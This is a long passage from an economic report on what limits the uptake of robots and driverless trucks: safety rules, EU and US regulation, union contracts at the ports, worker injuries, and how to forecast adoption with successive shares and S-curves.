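A fence is the simplest safeguard. If people and robots have to share the floor, the installer can limit the robot's force so that contact does no harm, but this usually means light loads and low speeds. The alternative is to have sensors slow or stop the robot before anyone reaches it. The distance at which it has to start reacting is roughly

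1.6 × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + stopping distance + safety margin,

where 1.6 metres a second is the assumed walking speed. Suppose an arm moves at 2 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.5 seconds and half a metre to stop. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the distance is 0.96 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3, or about 2 metres. In a three-metre aisle, the robot would have to stop for almost everyone who walked past.

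Stopping the robot whenever people come too close can cost more than the safety equipment. If this happens 40 times an hour and each stop lasts 20 seconds, the robot loses 22% of its working time. For the two-shift, $500,000 robot cell in the cost examples, annual labour savings would fall from $135,000 to $105,000, and the payback period would rise from 5.9 years to 9.1. Spending another $30,000 to fence off the area and move the walkway would bring the payback period back down to 6.2 years. The rules therefore cost much less to follow at sites that can keep people and robots apart.

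Safety rules have not prevented Amazon from using robots very widely, although most of its robots work in areas closed to people. Strict rules have evidently not kept robots out of Germany either. Machinery law is binding there, and the country has long had more robots per factory worker than the United States, though its large car industry accounts for much of the difference.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

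From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It applies directly in every member state, whereas each country had to write the old directive into its own law. Manufacturers can still certify most machines themselves, but they need an outside assessor if a safety function depends on software that changes its own behaviour through machine learning.

This requirement matters less for current warehouse robots than it may seem. A picking arm can use machine learning to choose its grip while an ordinary laser scanner stops it when someone approaches. The requirement doesn't apply to that arm because the learning software has no safety function. It would apply if a self-learning camera system decided whether the object in front of the arm was a person.

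The regulation also requires protection against tampering with safety software and sets requirements for driverless mobile machines. A warehouse that substantially modifies a machine, creating a new hazard or increasing an existing one, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. That could discourage warehouses from adapting older equipment, but a single set of rules makes it easier to sell one design across the EU. Nobody can yet measure the effect on uptake, because the regulation has not started to apply.

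### Quota laws and tax rules

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. These employers must tell workers about any quota, and can't enforce one that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York, Minnesota and Washington later passed similar laws. In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses. Amazon denied using fixed quotas and appealed.

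Quota laws can encourage automation indirectly by raising the cost of human labour. If a picker slows from 300 items an hour to 270, the labour cost of each item rises by 11%. The laws have no such effect if employers were already setting quotas that workers could meet safely. There is little evidence on whether the laws have increased automation. A researcher could test this by comparing automation at independent warehouses just above and just below the 100-worker threshold, before and after 2022.

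US tax law encourages equipment purchases more directly. A 2025 federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it. If the whole cost of the $500,000 cell qualifies, the deduction is immediately worth $105,000 at the 21% federal corporate tax rate. Spread evenly over five years, the same deduction would be worth about $87,600 today at a 10% cost of capital. Deducting the full cost in the first year is therefore worth about $17,400 more, or 3.5% of the price, to a company with enough taxable profit to use the deduction.

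A 3.5% discount is about as much as robot prices fall in a year. It could decide a close case, but it won't make a robot cell that runs only one shift worth buying. North American robot orders rose only 2% in the first half of 2026, by the trade association's count, so the tax change didn't cause an obvious surge, although other things affect orders too.

### Where driverless trucks may run

In the United States, federal agencies regulate vehicle safety and the operation of interstate trucks, while states control licensing, registration and traffic law. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, interprets its rules as not requiring a human driver. FreightWaves' *DOT moves to clear the road for self-driving trucks* describes a bill that would write this interpretation into law and exempt fully autonomous trucks from limits on drivers' hours and from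 drug testing.

The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026. The strategy is not binding and leaves the division between federal and state powers unchanged (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). FMCSA is still drafting rules on how companies should operate, inspect, repair and maintain driverless trucks, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). In a summer letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Transportation Secretary also asked for a pilot programme that could override the "patchwork of State laws".

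For now, then, a company's prospects depend heavily on the state. California and Texas took opposite approaches.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless heavy trucks | Banned until April 2026 | Allowed since 2017 |
| Stage reached in 2026 | Testing with a safety driver | Commercial freight |
| Needed for commercial use | Two rounds of testing, a safety case and a permit | State authorisation, under a 2025 law |

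California's ban covered autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. To run trucks commercially now, a company has to test them for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 miles without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It also has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

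A larger fleet can complete the million miles sooner. If each truck covers 125,000 miles a year, ten trucks would need almost ten months and two would need four years. The requirement delays a large developer only slightly, but it could keep a small one out of the state.

Aurora and Kodiak, two US developers of self-driving trucks, received the first test permits in August. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel and that the trucks must avoid roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route. The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed, arguing that the state hadn't properly studied their economic impact or the risk to other road users. If the union wins, even testing could become illegal again.

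### The dispute over warning triangles

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules require the driver to set out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do this. The rule doesn't ban driverless trucks, but complying with it can cancel much of the savings from removing the driver.

If a company wanted someone to be able to reach any stopped truck on a 1,000-mile route within ten minutes, it could station people along the route. At 60 mph, each person could cover ten miles in either direction, so the company would need 50 posts and about 210 people to staff them day and night. With 25 trucks on the route, that would be more than eight people per truck, and it would be cheaper to put an observer in every cab. With 1,000 trucks, it would be only about one person for every five trucks.

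In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. FMCSA refused in December 2024 because the companies hadn't provided enough data to support the change, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. Aurora sued, then said it would drop the case after receiving a three-month waiver in October 2025, as CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* reports. Another waiver covered 10 July to 9 October 2026. Shortly before it expired, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption for qualifying autonomous trucks (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*).

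The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, had argued that regulators should wait until the technology was perfected, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). Perfection is too high a standard, since human drivers don't meet it either. A better objection is that a triangle well behind the truck can warn traffic before it comes round a bend, while a beacon on the cab may still be out of sight. But the beacon starts flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along the highway to set it up. Tests of how soon approaching drivers notice each device could show which matters more.

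### What held the trucks back

Very few driverless trucks carry freight commercially. Aurora had 25 operating in the summer of 2026, and its chief executive expected "a couple of hundred" by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Land Line gives Aurora's fleet as 109, but that figure probably includes trucks that still run with a driver. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kodiak had ten driverless trucks operating for Atlas Energy Solutions in late 2025. They carry sand for oil drilling, largely on private roads.

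These two fleets have about 35 trucks in total. Even if each truck did the work of three drivers, they would replace about 105 of the more than two million heavy-truck drivers in the United States, or 0.005%. If Aurora reached its target of 200 trucks, the share would still be below 0.05%.

Texas provides the best evidence on what caused the delay. The state had allowed driverless vehicles for nearly eight years before Aurora began commercial driverless trips there in spring 2025, so state law can't explain those years. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) says the early 2020s left the industry "a graveyard of failed startups", even though companies could operate in a state as large as Texas.

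The triangle rule didn't stop the launch either. Aurora said in *Standing Up for Safety*, written after the refusal, that it could still comply with the existing rules when its driverless trucks started running that April. For much of the following year, an observer rode in the cab at the request of one of Aurora's partners, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), so the rule would have added little burden. Aurora planned to remove the observer by moving to new hardware on a different make of truck.

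Nine months after the October 2025 waiver, Aurora still had only 25 trucks operating and expected most of its growth to come from the new model. This suggests hardware limited it more than the rules did. But a three-month waiver is a poor basis for ordering hundreds of trucks, so the five-year exemption may have a larger effect.

Kodiak's delay appears to be mostly technical. In September 2026, the company said its own safety case for long-haul driverless trips was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Proving that a truck is safe takes time even where no law sets a minimum mileage.

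FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* notes that California's ban forced many firms based in the state to test in places such as Texas. This doesn't show that the ban reduced the national total of testing. The ban's drawback becomes clearer once the trucks work well, because a driverless truck that can go from Texas to Los Angeles but has to pick up a driver at the state line loses part of its advantage on the whole trip.

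Overdrive's *DOT says it's full steam ahead on autonomous trucking rollout* argues that rules requiring manual actions, including the one on warning triangles, have held back adoption. The rules may well have discouraged investment or complicated truck designs. But the trucks in Texas started running before regulators removed these requirements, so the rules didn't make deployment impossible.

### Scoring regulation task by task

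Most feasibility scores leave the law out. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, a George Washington University working paper, score it separately. They had three language models rate 23,850 combinations of tasks and work activities from O*NET. For each, the models considered what it would take for AI to cut a worker's time by at least half, and gave ratings from 0 to 4 on three scales:

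- **Cognitive complexity:** from self-evident work (0) through procedures (1), judgement in context (2) and expert reasoning (3) to the creation of new methods (4).
- **Deployment difficulty:** from purely digital work (0) through sensing or moving around (1), handling objects in engineered surroundings (2) and handling them in variable surroundings (3) to fast physical work where a five-second pause would cause failure (4).
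- **Regulatory restrictions:** from no barrier (0) through social norms (1), professional standards or liability (2) and statute (3) to acts that only a person can perform, such as giving sworn testimony (4).

Weighted by working time, 40.2% of US labour is purely digital, needs at most judgement in context, and faces no professional or legal barrier. Another 19.6% has a regulatory rating of 2 or more: 11.5% is subject to professional standards or liability, 8.0% is subject to statute, and 0.1% consists of acts reserved for people.

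Without the regulatory condition, the share of work AI could reach rises from 40.2% to 44.7%, so regulation alone accounts for 4.5 percentage points. The full 19.6% cannot be added to the 40.2% because much of that work is also physical or requires expert reasoning.

None of the 40.2% is physical work, so the figure has almost no bearing on lifting, picking or driving. A more relevant category for warehouses is handling objects in engineered surroundings with no more than judgement in context, which takes up 16.0% of US labour time. Of this, 14.8 points face no professional or legal barrier, so such barriers affect about 7% of the work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga conclude that cognitive and physical difficulty limit automation far more than regulation does in most of the economy.

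That fits warehouses, where workers don't need a professional licence to move cartons. But the regulatory scale covers only who may do a task and whether they may use AI to help, not machine safety rules. Moving cartons could therefore score 0 even at a site where the robot has to stop whenever someone walks past.

The scale has the opposite problem for trucks. The paper groups driving that requires a commercial licence under statute, but the rating is about AI assisting a licensed driver. Whether a truck may operate without a driver is a separate legal question, and the answer differs between California and Texas. The ratings are also uncertain, since the share of tasks rated as restricted in 18 occupations ranged from 11% to 44% depending on the model used.

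### How much of the gap regulation explains

There is a fairly strong case that regulation matters little in warehouses. The robots work on private premises, no state bans them, and companies that want them can install them by the thousand. Walmart's problems were with frozen turkeys, oversized boxes and breakdowns, not regulation. When a site needs a safety fence, it usually costs little compared with buying and integrating the robot.

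The best argument against this view is that some integration costs are safety costs. One reason to build a separate space for robots is to keep people out, and a warehouse with low ceilings and narrow aisles may have no room for one. Yet most owners would separate people from a fast, heavy machine even if no standard required it, because injuries are expensive and robots work better without people in the way. The effect of regulation is therefore limited to the precautions that owners would otherwise skip.

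Laws can have a larger effect in trucking, where they can rule out an entire state, but a state ban can explain only part of the gap between feasible and actual automation. Suppose a trucking company could technically automate 60% of its driving hours, currently automates none, and does 15% of its driving in a state that bans driverless trucks. If the feasible share is the same everywhere, the ban directly accounts for 9 of the 60 percentage points, and trips that cross the state line might add a few more. Other factors must explain the remaining gap in states where the trucks are legal. In Texas, the main ones so far have been hardware and proof of safety.

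## Workers, unions and managers

How much a company automates also depends on how easily it can hire people, what its workers will accept and whether its managers can run the machines. Each of these can raise or lower uptake. For example, robots are more attractive when workers are scarce than when temporary staff are easy to find.

### Low pay and high turnover

Low wages weaken the case for a machine because each hour of labour it saves is worth less. A 10% rise in labour costs would shorten the payback period of the hypothetical two-shift robot cell from 5.9 years to 5.1, and a 10% fall would lengthen it to 7.0. Temporary staff weaken the case further because an employer can stop paying for them when orders fall.

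High turnover can both encourage and discourage automation. If a warehouse has to refill every job once a year, and recruiting and training each new worker costs $3,000, turnover adds about 7% to a yearly labour cost of $45,000 per job, which makes automation more attractive. Turnover also lets an employer reduce its workforce without layoffs, as Walmart expects to do. But robots save less labour when workers are slow to clear exceptions, as newcomers may be. In the earlier example of robots that succeed on 99% of picks, exceptions take 25 minutes of labour an hour. If newcomers needed twice as long for each one, the labour saved would fall from 95 minutes an hour to 70.

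*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) cites two historical examples that support the link between scarce labour and automation. After the United States excluded temporary Mexican farm workers, farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise. In the 1980s, metal and equipment plants automated more in US cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants.

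### Ageing and robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo's own study asks whether ageing countries adopt more robots. Their reasoning is that younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work, so a shortage of them raises its cost. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55, using forecasts for the later years because a robot lasts about 12 years and buyers have to look ahead. They then compared this with the growth in industrial robots across 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. Their main estimate is

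yearly increase in robots per 1,000 industrial workers = 0.73 × ageing + the effects of other factors.

The other factors include income, population, schooling and region. Germany's ratio rises by roughly 0.20 more than the US ratio, which implies about 0.15 extra robots per 1,000 workers a year (0.73 × 0.20). Over 21 years, that adds up to three robots per 1,000 workers, around half of the difference in robot adoption between the two countries. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation across countries.

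Automation might also affect ageing, for instance by changing how many young migrants a country attracts. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, before most of the robots existed, and found a very similar link between ageing and robot use. The link also held when they adjusted for union bargaining and employment protection. Ageing did not predict greater use of computers or manual machine tools, which is consistent with companies specifically replacing manual workers.

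This is strong evidence for factories, but the data cover industrial robots, few of which work in warehouses. Warehouse work is also physical, so the same mechanism probably applies. The size of the effect may be quite different, because a warehouse can recruit from shops and restaurants more easily than a factory can replace an experienced welder.

### Minimum wages

The newest evidence on wages comes from *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. According to Lichtenberg's *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (2026), it covers about 240,000 US manufacturing firms between 1992 and 2021. The researchers used customs records to see when each firm first imported robots, then compared firms in neighbouring counties across a state border, where local economies are similar but minimum wages differ.

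In this comparison, a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with an increase in robot adoption equal to 8.4% of the average rate. If 1% of firms would otherwise have adopted robots, about 1.08% would do so with the higher minimum wage. If the effect grew in proportion, a 50% higher minimum wage would raise the share to only about 1.4%.

The pattern is similar in other countries, but it varies between firms. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, medium-sized and large manufacturers became more likely to import robots, although the effect across all manufacturers was not significant. Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015, and Lichtenberg reports that the plants most likely to respond with robots had many workers doing simple, routine manual tasks. A wage increase therefore seems to encourage automation most in companies that have enough routine work to keep a robot in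 use and enough money to buy one.

None of these studies covers warehouses, and the US study also omits robots that firms bought from domestic suppliers. Many US warehouse workers earn well above the legal minimum wage. The median hand mover made $18.72 an hour in 2024, when the federal minimum was $7.25. A higher minimum would raise labour costs mainly in states where the minimum is already close to warehouse pay.

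### The East Coast port dispute

Unions can affect automation more directly by negotiating over the machines. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers at US ports from Maine to Texas, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) represents their employers. Their contract that ran until September 2024 prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment (S&P Global, 2023). It allowed partial automation only with protections for workers. Much of the dispute over its replacement therefore concerned semi-automated equipment, such as yard cranes that stack containers by themselves but need a person for some movements.

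The union first broke off talks in June 2024 over an automated truck gate in Mobile, Alabama. On 1 October, dockworkers along the whole coast went on strike. They wanted higher pay and protection from driverless trucks, automated cranes and automated gates, according to Fortune (2024). The strike ended after three days with a tentative agreement on wages and an extension of the old contract to 15 January 2025 (Schuler, 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*).

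The dispute over automation remained unresolved. In November the union halted talks again and accused employers of pushing for semi-automation, in a statement quoted in *Zero automation tolerance* (Angell, 2024). The employers answered in *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (USMX, 2024) that most ports had little new land and needed technology to move more cargo through existing sites. In December, President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders and spoke out against port automation.

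The two sides reached a deal in January, a week before the extension expired. Nearly 99% of voting members approved it in February, and it runs until 30 September 2030. The text of USMX's *Master Contract*, signed on 11 March 2025, sets these rules:

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling equipment that work without human interaction | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships | Banned |
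| Automation or AI that performs clerical work | Banned |
| New remotely operated yard cranes | Allowed, with a union operator controlling movements to and from ships and trucks |
| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement on staffing, or after a set procedure |
| Minor technology that doesn't change jobs or reduce hours | Can skip the procedure if both sides agree |

Before buying anything, the employer notifies the union, and local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a national committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If the committee also fails, the matter goes to binding arbitration within another 30 days. The union can therefore delay a permitted technology for six months or more but can't block it indefinitely. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

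The staffing rule for yard cranes may matter as much as the bans. The contract requires at least one operator for each new crane when a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If a terminal had 20 such cranes and one remote operator could safely handle four, it would need five operators without the rule but at least 20 with it. The cranes could still pay for themselves by stacking containers more densely, which fits the employers' argument about land, but they would save much less labour.

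The contract also makes labour more expensive. Top basic pay rises 62%, from $39 an hour to $63 in the final year. For a full-time year of 2,080 hours, that is an increase from about $81,000 to $131,000, before overtime and benefits. Replacing a worker on top pay with a machine will then save employers roughly $50,000 a year more than it does now, so they will have a stronger reason to seek automation when the contract expires.

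The Maritime Executive reports that Harold Daggett, the union's president, said the deal gave "full protections against automation", while news agencies described it as a compromise. The deal's text supports the agencies' description. Labor Notes' pro-union article *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* also says employers may introduce partial automation if they guarantee jobs.

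On the West Coast, a different union agreed to a contract that bars it from interfering with labour-saving devices and expressly recognises "robotic-operated marine terminals", according to the employers' association, PMA. At the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, driverless trucks and automated cranes do work that the East Coast contract reserves for people. Since the same federal labour law applies on both coasts, the contrast suggests that bargaining affects whether terminals automate. Yet people still drive the equipment at most West Coast terminals, so permission alone isn't enough to make terminals automate.

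### Whether automated ports are more productive

Automated ports aren't clearly more productive, which gives terminal operators another reason to hesitate. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* (2021) counted 53 terminals with some automation, around 4% of the world's container capacity (Hansa, 2021). None had fully automated the cranes that serve ships. The forum found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size mattered more, according to Freight News. A later review by CENIT, a Spanish transport research centre, found that recent research and industry data point to lower productivity at automated terminals, although CENIT expects better technology to change this, according to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*.

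Operators are more positive. *Container terminal automation* surveyed senior representatives of automated terminals and found that most of the benefits they had expected materialised. The representatives have a reason to defend their own investments, but both findings can be true because productivity and cost are different measures. Suppose a conventional terminal moves 30 containers per crane an hour with $1,200 of labour, and an automated one moves 27 with $600. The automated terminal is 10% less productive per crane, but its labour cost per container is about $22 instead of $40. Whether it is cheaper overall depends on the cost of the equipment and of keeping ships waiting.

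The 4% figure also limits how much unions can explain, because it is worldwide and most of the other 96% of capacity was outside the area the ILA's contract covers. Port officials told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that operators consider labour along with costs, priorities and operations when deciding whether to automate.

Dockworkers also have unusual power because a strike along a whole coast leaves shippers few alternatives. But if workers at one warehouse strike, a retailer can often supply its shops from another. The port dispute is therefore good evidence of what a strong union can achieve, but a poor guide to the typical warehouse.

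### Works councils and robots

Many European workplaces have a works council or similar body of elected employees, which management has to inform and consult about major changes. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2021) used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots than otherwise similar workplaces without it. This suggests that worker representation does not generally block automation.

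Representation could help companies adopt robots. Employees may point out problems before a robot arrives, and a council can negotiate retraining in return for cooperation. A council that obtains higher pay also gives the employer another reason to buy robots. But the study shows a correlation, and well-managed companies may simply be more likely to have both robots and good relations with their staff. Where employees gain a legal right to representation once a workplace reaches a certain size, researchers can test the effect better by comparing workplaces just above and just below that size.

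German evidence is more mixed. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that workplaces with a council had less digital technology overall. However, where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology. This exception could plausibly apply to warehouse jobs such as unloading trailers. German works councils can't call strikes, so their influence differs from that of the ILA.

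### What managers say

Managers who decide on warehouse technology often mention their workforce as an obstacle. In *The Future of Warehousing*, an MIT thesis, Lavia (2025) asked 322 of them to rate six workforce challenges from "not at all" to "extremely" challenging. Hiring and keeping skilled people ranked first. Resistance to change was a close second and received the most "extremely" ratings. Gaps in skills ranked third, followed by training that doesn't match changing jobs and the cost of retraining. Managers were least concerned about workers losing their jobs.

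The survey can't show whether these problems matter more than price or reliability, because all six options concerned the workforce. Lavia asked managers, but not workers, about resistance to change. Lavia recruited respondents through a supply-chain education newsletter, social media, emails and a commercial panel. More than half worked mainly in logistics services, so the results are relevant to third-party logistics firms. However, readers of an education newsletter may care more than most about skills. Lavia also found that companies with more extensive technology plans followed recommended workforce practices more closely, but this may be because larger companies have more money for both.

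An older review started from a wider list of barriers. In 2022, Perotti, Bastidas Santacruz and colleagues, in *Logistics 4.0 in warehousing*, examined 56 papers on robots, connected sensors and other digital technology in warehouses. They counted how many discussed each type of barrier:

| Type of barrier | Papers |
|---|---|
| Technological, such as outdated systems | 14 |
| Safety and security, such as cyberattacks | 14 |
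| Economic, such as high investment costs | 12 |
| Strategic, such as the lack of a standard solution | 6 |
| Cultural, such as companies not being ready | 6 |

Culture came joint last in the review, while resistance to change came second in the MIT survey. Much of this difference is probably due to the options each one offered. The review counted the barriers researchers wrote about up to early 2021, so its figures don't measure how often a barrier stopped a project. A paper could mention cyberattacks as a risk without finding any warehouse that had rejected a machine because of that risk.

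Even a survey with a complete list of barriers would be weak evidence of causes, because companies often discover a barrier only after they start. Suppose 15 of 20 warehouses with robots (75%) say that skills are a serious problem, compared with 24 of 80 without robots (30%). A barrier that prevented adoption should be more common among the warehouses without robots. Managers may also blame their staff for a project that failed because the managers chose the wrong machine.

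A better test is to remove the barrier and see whether warehouses automate more. A regional training programme could offer free robot-maintenance courses to half of the warehouses that apply, chosen at random, and compare how many robots each half uses two years later. The minimum-wage study also compares what firms did, in its case under different wage laws, so it doesn't depend on anyone's explanation.

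### Injuries, pace and monitoring

Workers' experience with an automated system could affect whether it stays in use. Most of the field evidence comes from Amazon, and it is mixed. Will Evans's investigation for the news organisation Reveal, *How Amazon hid its safety crisis* (2020), found that serious injury rates from 2016 to 2019 were over 50% higher in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its conventional ones. Once robots brought the shelves to the pickers, the pace expected of them rose from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400.

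Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, also compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. They found about 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic warehouses, but 77% more injuries that were less severe. Their result differs from Reveal's partly because Reveal counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious. Both results are consistent with work shifting from walking and carrying to fast, repetitive reaching.

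An employer may have good financial reasons to keep robots even if more people get hurt. For example, a group of conventional warehouses might have 100 severe injuries a year, costing the employer $40,000 each, and 100 minor ones, costing $1,500 each. If robots changed injury rates as much as Burtch and colleagues found, the same warehouses would have 60 severe and 177 minor injuries. Total injuries would rise from 200 to 237, but their cost would fall from $4.15 million to about $2.67 million. Amazon kept adding robots throughout this period, so injuries evidently didn't persuade it to give them up.

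Monitoring can cause a separate dispute, because the devices that direct people's work also record it. In January 2024, France's data protection authority announced a €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse company, which disputed the findings. The authority objected to measures that flagged a worker for scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, or for leaving the scanner idle for ten minutes or more. It did not object to the scanners themselves, so an employer can stop using such measures and keep the equipment, just as it can slow the pace at a picking station without removing the robots.

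Slowing the pace of work at a robotic station affects the return on the investment. If the station was meant to handle 400 items an hour and the employer lowers the target to 300 to reduce injuries, each picker handles a quarter fewer items than planned. A buyer should calculate the return using a pace that people can sustain for a whole shift, and check that pace against injuries and resignations at sites that already use the system.

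## Forecasting uptake from a feasibility estimate

A feasibility estimate covers what existing machines could do, but not when they will do it. A forecast also requires estimates of how much of the feasible work machines will do reliably, how much of that will be profitable to automate, whether laws and people will allow it, and how quickly companies will install the machines. The simplest method is to express each estimate as a share and multiply the shares.

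### Multiplying successive shares

Suppose existing machines could do 60% of the hours people now work in an invented sector.

| Step | Share that passes | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Existing machines can do the work | 60% | 60% |
| They do it reliably on existing sites | Half | 30% |
| They cost no more than workers | A third | 10% |
| The law allows it and people accept it | 90% | 9% |
| Owners install the machines within ten years | Half | 4.5% |

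The forecast is that in ten years, machines will be doing 4.5% of the hours people work now. If machines already do 5% of the sector's work, total uptake would then be 5% + 0.045 × 95%, or about 9.3%.

Changing one share at a time shows where better information would help most. If machines could do 90% of the hours instead of 60%, the result would be

0.9 × 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 6.75%.

Doubling any of the shares doubles the forecast, so raising the share that pays from a third to two-thirds would bring it to 9%. The feasible share can't double because it starts at 60%. Even if machines could do everything, the forecast would be only 7.5%, and removing every legal and social obstacle instead would raise it only to 5%. Feasibility is the first number to check when measuring today's uptake gap, but a forecaster should spend more time on reliability, cost and the speed of installation.

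Each share has to be a share of only the work that passed the previous step, or the forecaster may count the same obstacle twice. For example, Anthropic's 24% figure for physical work already excludes tasks that need a space built for robots. A forecaster who halves that figure because many buildings are unsuitable has counted that obstacle twice. The reliability and cost steps can also overlap if the cost calculation includes the labour spent on exceptions.

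Modest uncertainty in each share produces a wide range of forecasts. Suppose the plausible ranges are 50–70% for feasibility, 35–65% for reliability, 20–50% for cost, 80–95% for permission and 30–70% for installation. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.8%, and multiplying the highest gives 15%. Both extremes would be very unlikely if the errors were unrelated, because they would partly cancel out, but in practice several shares tend to be too high or too low together.

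### Why the shares move together

A fall in robot prices most obviously raises the share of work that pays. Suppose it goes from a third to 60% in the invented sector, which on its own would raise the forecast from 4.5% to 8.1%. But cheaper machines also give owners a reason to replace old equipment early, so the share installed within ten years might rise from 50% to 60%. Some sites could afford a spare robot or extra sensors, which might raise the reliable share from 50% to 55%. Workers might resist more when more jobs are at stake, lowering the accepted share from 90% to 85%. With all four changes, the forecast is

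0.6 × 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.6 = 10.1%.

A forecast that changes only one share, as Anthropic's 40-year projection does with cost, leaves out these side effects.

When feasibility rises, the forecast can be too high. The 6.75% result holds only if the newly feasible work is as reliable and as cheap to automate as the rest, but it is usually harder, since machines learned to do it last. If machines did only a quarter of the extra 30 points reliably, and only a sixth of that were cost-effective to automate, the forecast would rise from 4.5% to just 5.1%.

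The effect of a rise in feasibility on uptake depends on why feasibility rises. Sartor and colleagues argue that robots able to cope with new tasks, objects and surroundings would do a wider range of work and also reduce deployment cost, integration time and the skill needed to run them. Such robots would raise the first three shares together, whereas a robot that learns one additional difficult task, such as folding shirts, would raise only the first.

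### How fast companies install machines

The share installed by a given date usually comes from an S-shaped curve, on which uptake grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. The usual formula is

U(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where U(t) is uptake in year t, C is the ceiling that uptake eventually approaches, m is the year it reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4 / k years.

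In the invented sector, uptake has a ceiling of 9% of hours, the share left before the installation step, and reaches half of that, 4.5%, in year 10. These figures don't determine how quickly uptake rises.

| Year | Uptake if k = 0.2 | Uptake if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 15 | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Both curves give the same ten-year forecast, but the slower one starts with about six times as much automation. Counting the machines already at work can therefore rule out one of them.

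Uptake follows an S-curve partly because later users learn from early ones. Growth is slow at first because few companies have results to show, and slow at the end because few potential buyers are left. It is faster in between because buyers can visit working sites and suppliers have fixed many of the early faults. Waiting can also make sense when a new technology might go badly wrong. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, cite a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption is best because each year without a disaster makes the next users more confident.

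Equipment life limits how fast sites automate. If conveyors and racking last 20 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, about 5% of sites are ready for new machines each year. The logistic curve rises by at most k / 4 of its ceiling per year, so k can't be above 0.2, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes at least 22 years. Owners can automate faster by scrapping equipment that still works, but the savings must then cover the loss.

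New buildings matter most for machines that need a space designed for them. Suppose a sector's floor space grows by 3% a year and nobody converts or demolishes an old warehouse. After ten years, new buildings make up 26% of the space, which is the most these machines could reach.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Yu and colleagues find that the share of S&P 500 companies using AI in production or more deeply rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. S-curves with ceilings of 100% and 50% fit those two points equally well, but the first reaches 80% in 2030 and the second only 47%. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the ceiling from other information, such as the successive shares, and revise it when prices or machines change.

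### McKinsey's dates

The McKinsey Global Institute works with dates instead of fixed shares. In the model behind its 2017 report *A Future That Works*, each work activity goes through four stages:

- **Capability:** when machines will reach the level the activity requires in each capability.
- **Development:** how long companies will take to turn those capabilities into a product.
- **Cost:** when the product will become cheaper than the workers who do the activity in a given country.
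- **Adoption:** how quickly buyers will then install it, based on S-curves for earlier technologies, which took from under a decade to nearly three decades to spread.

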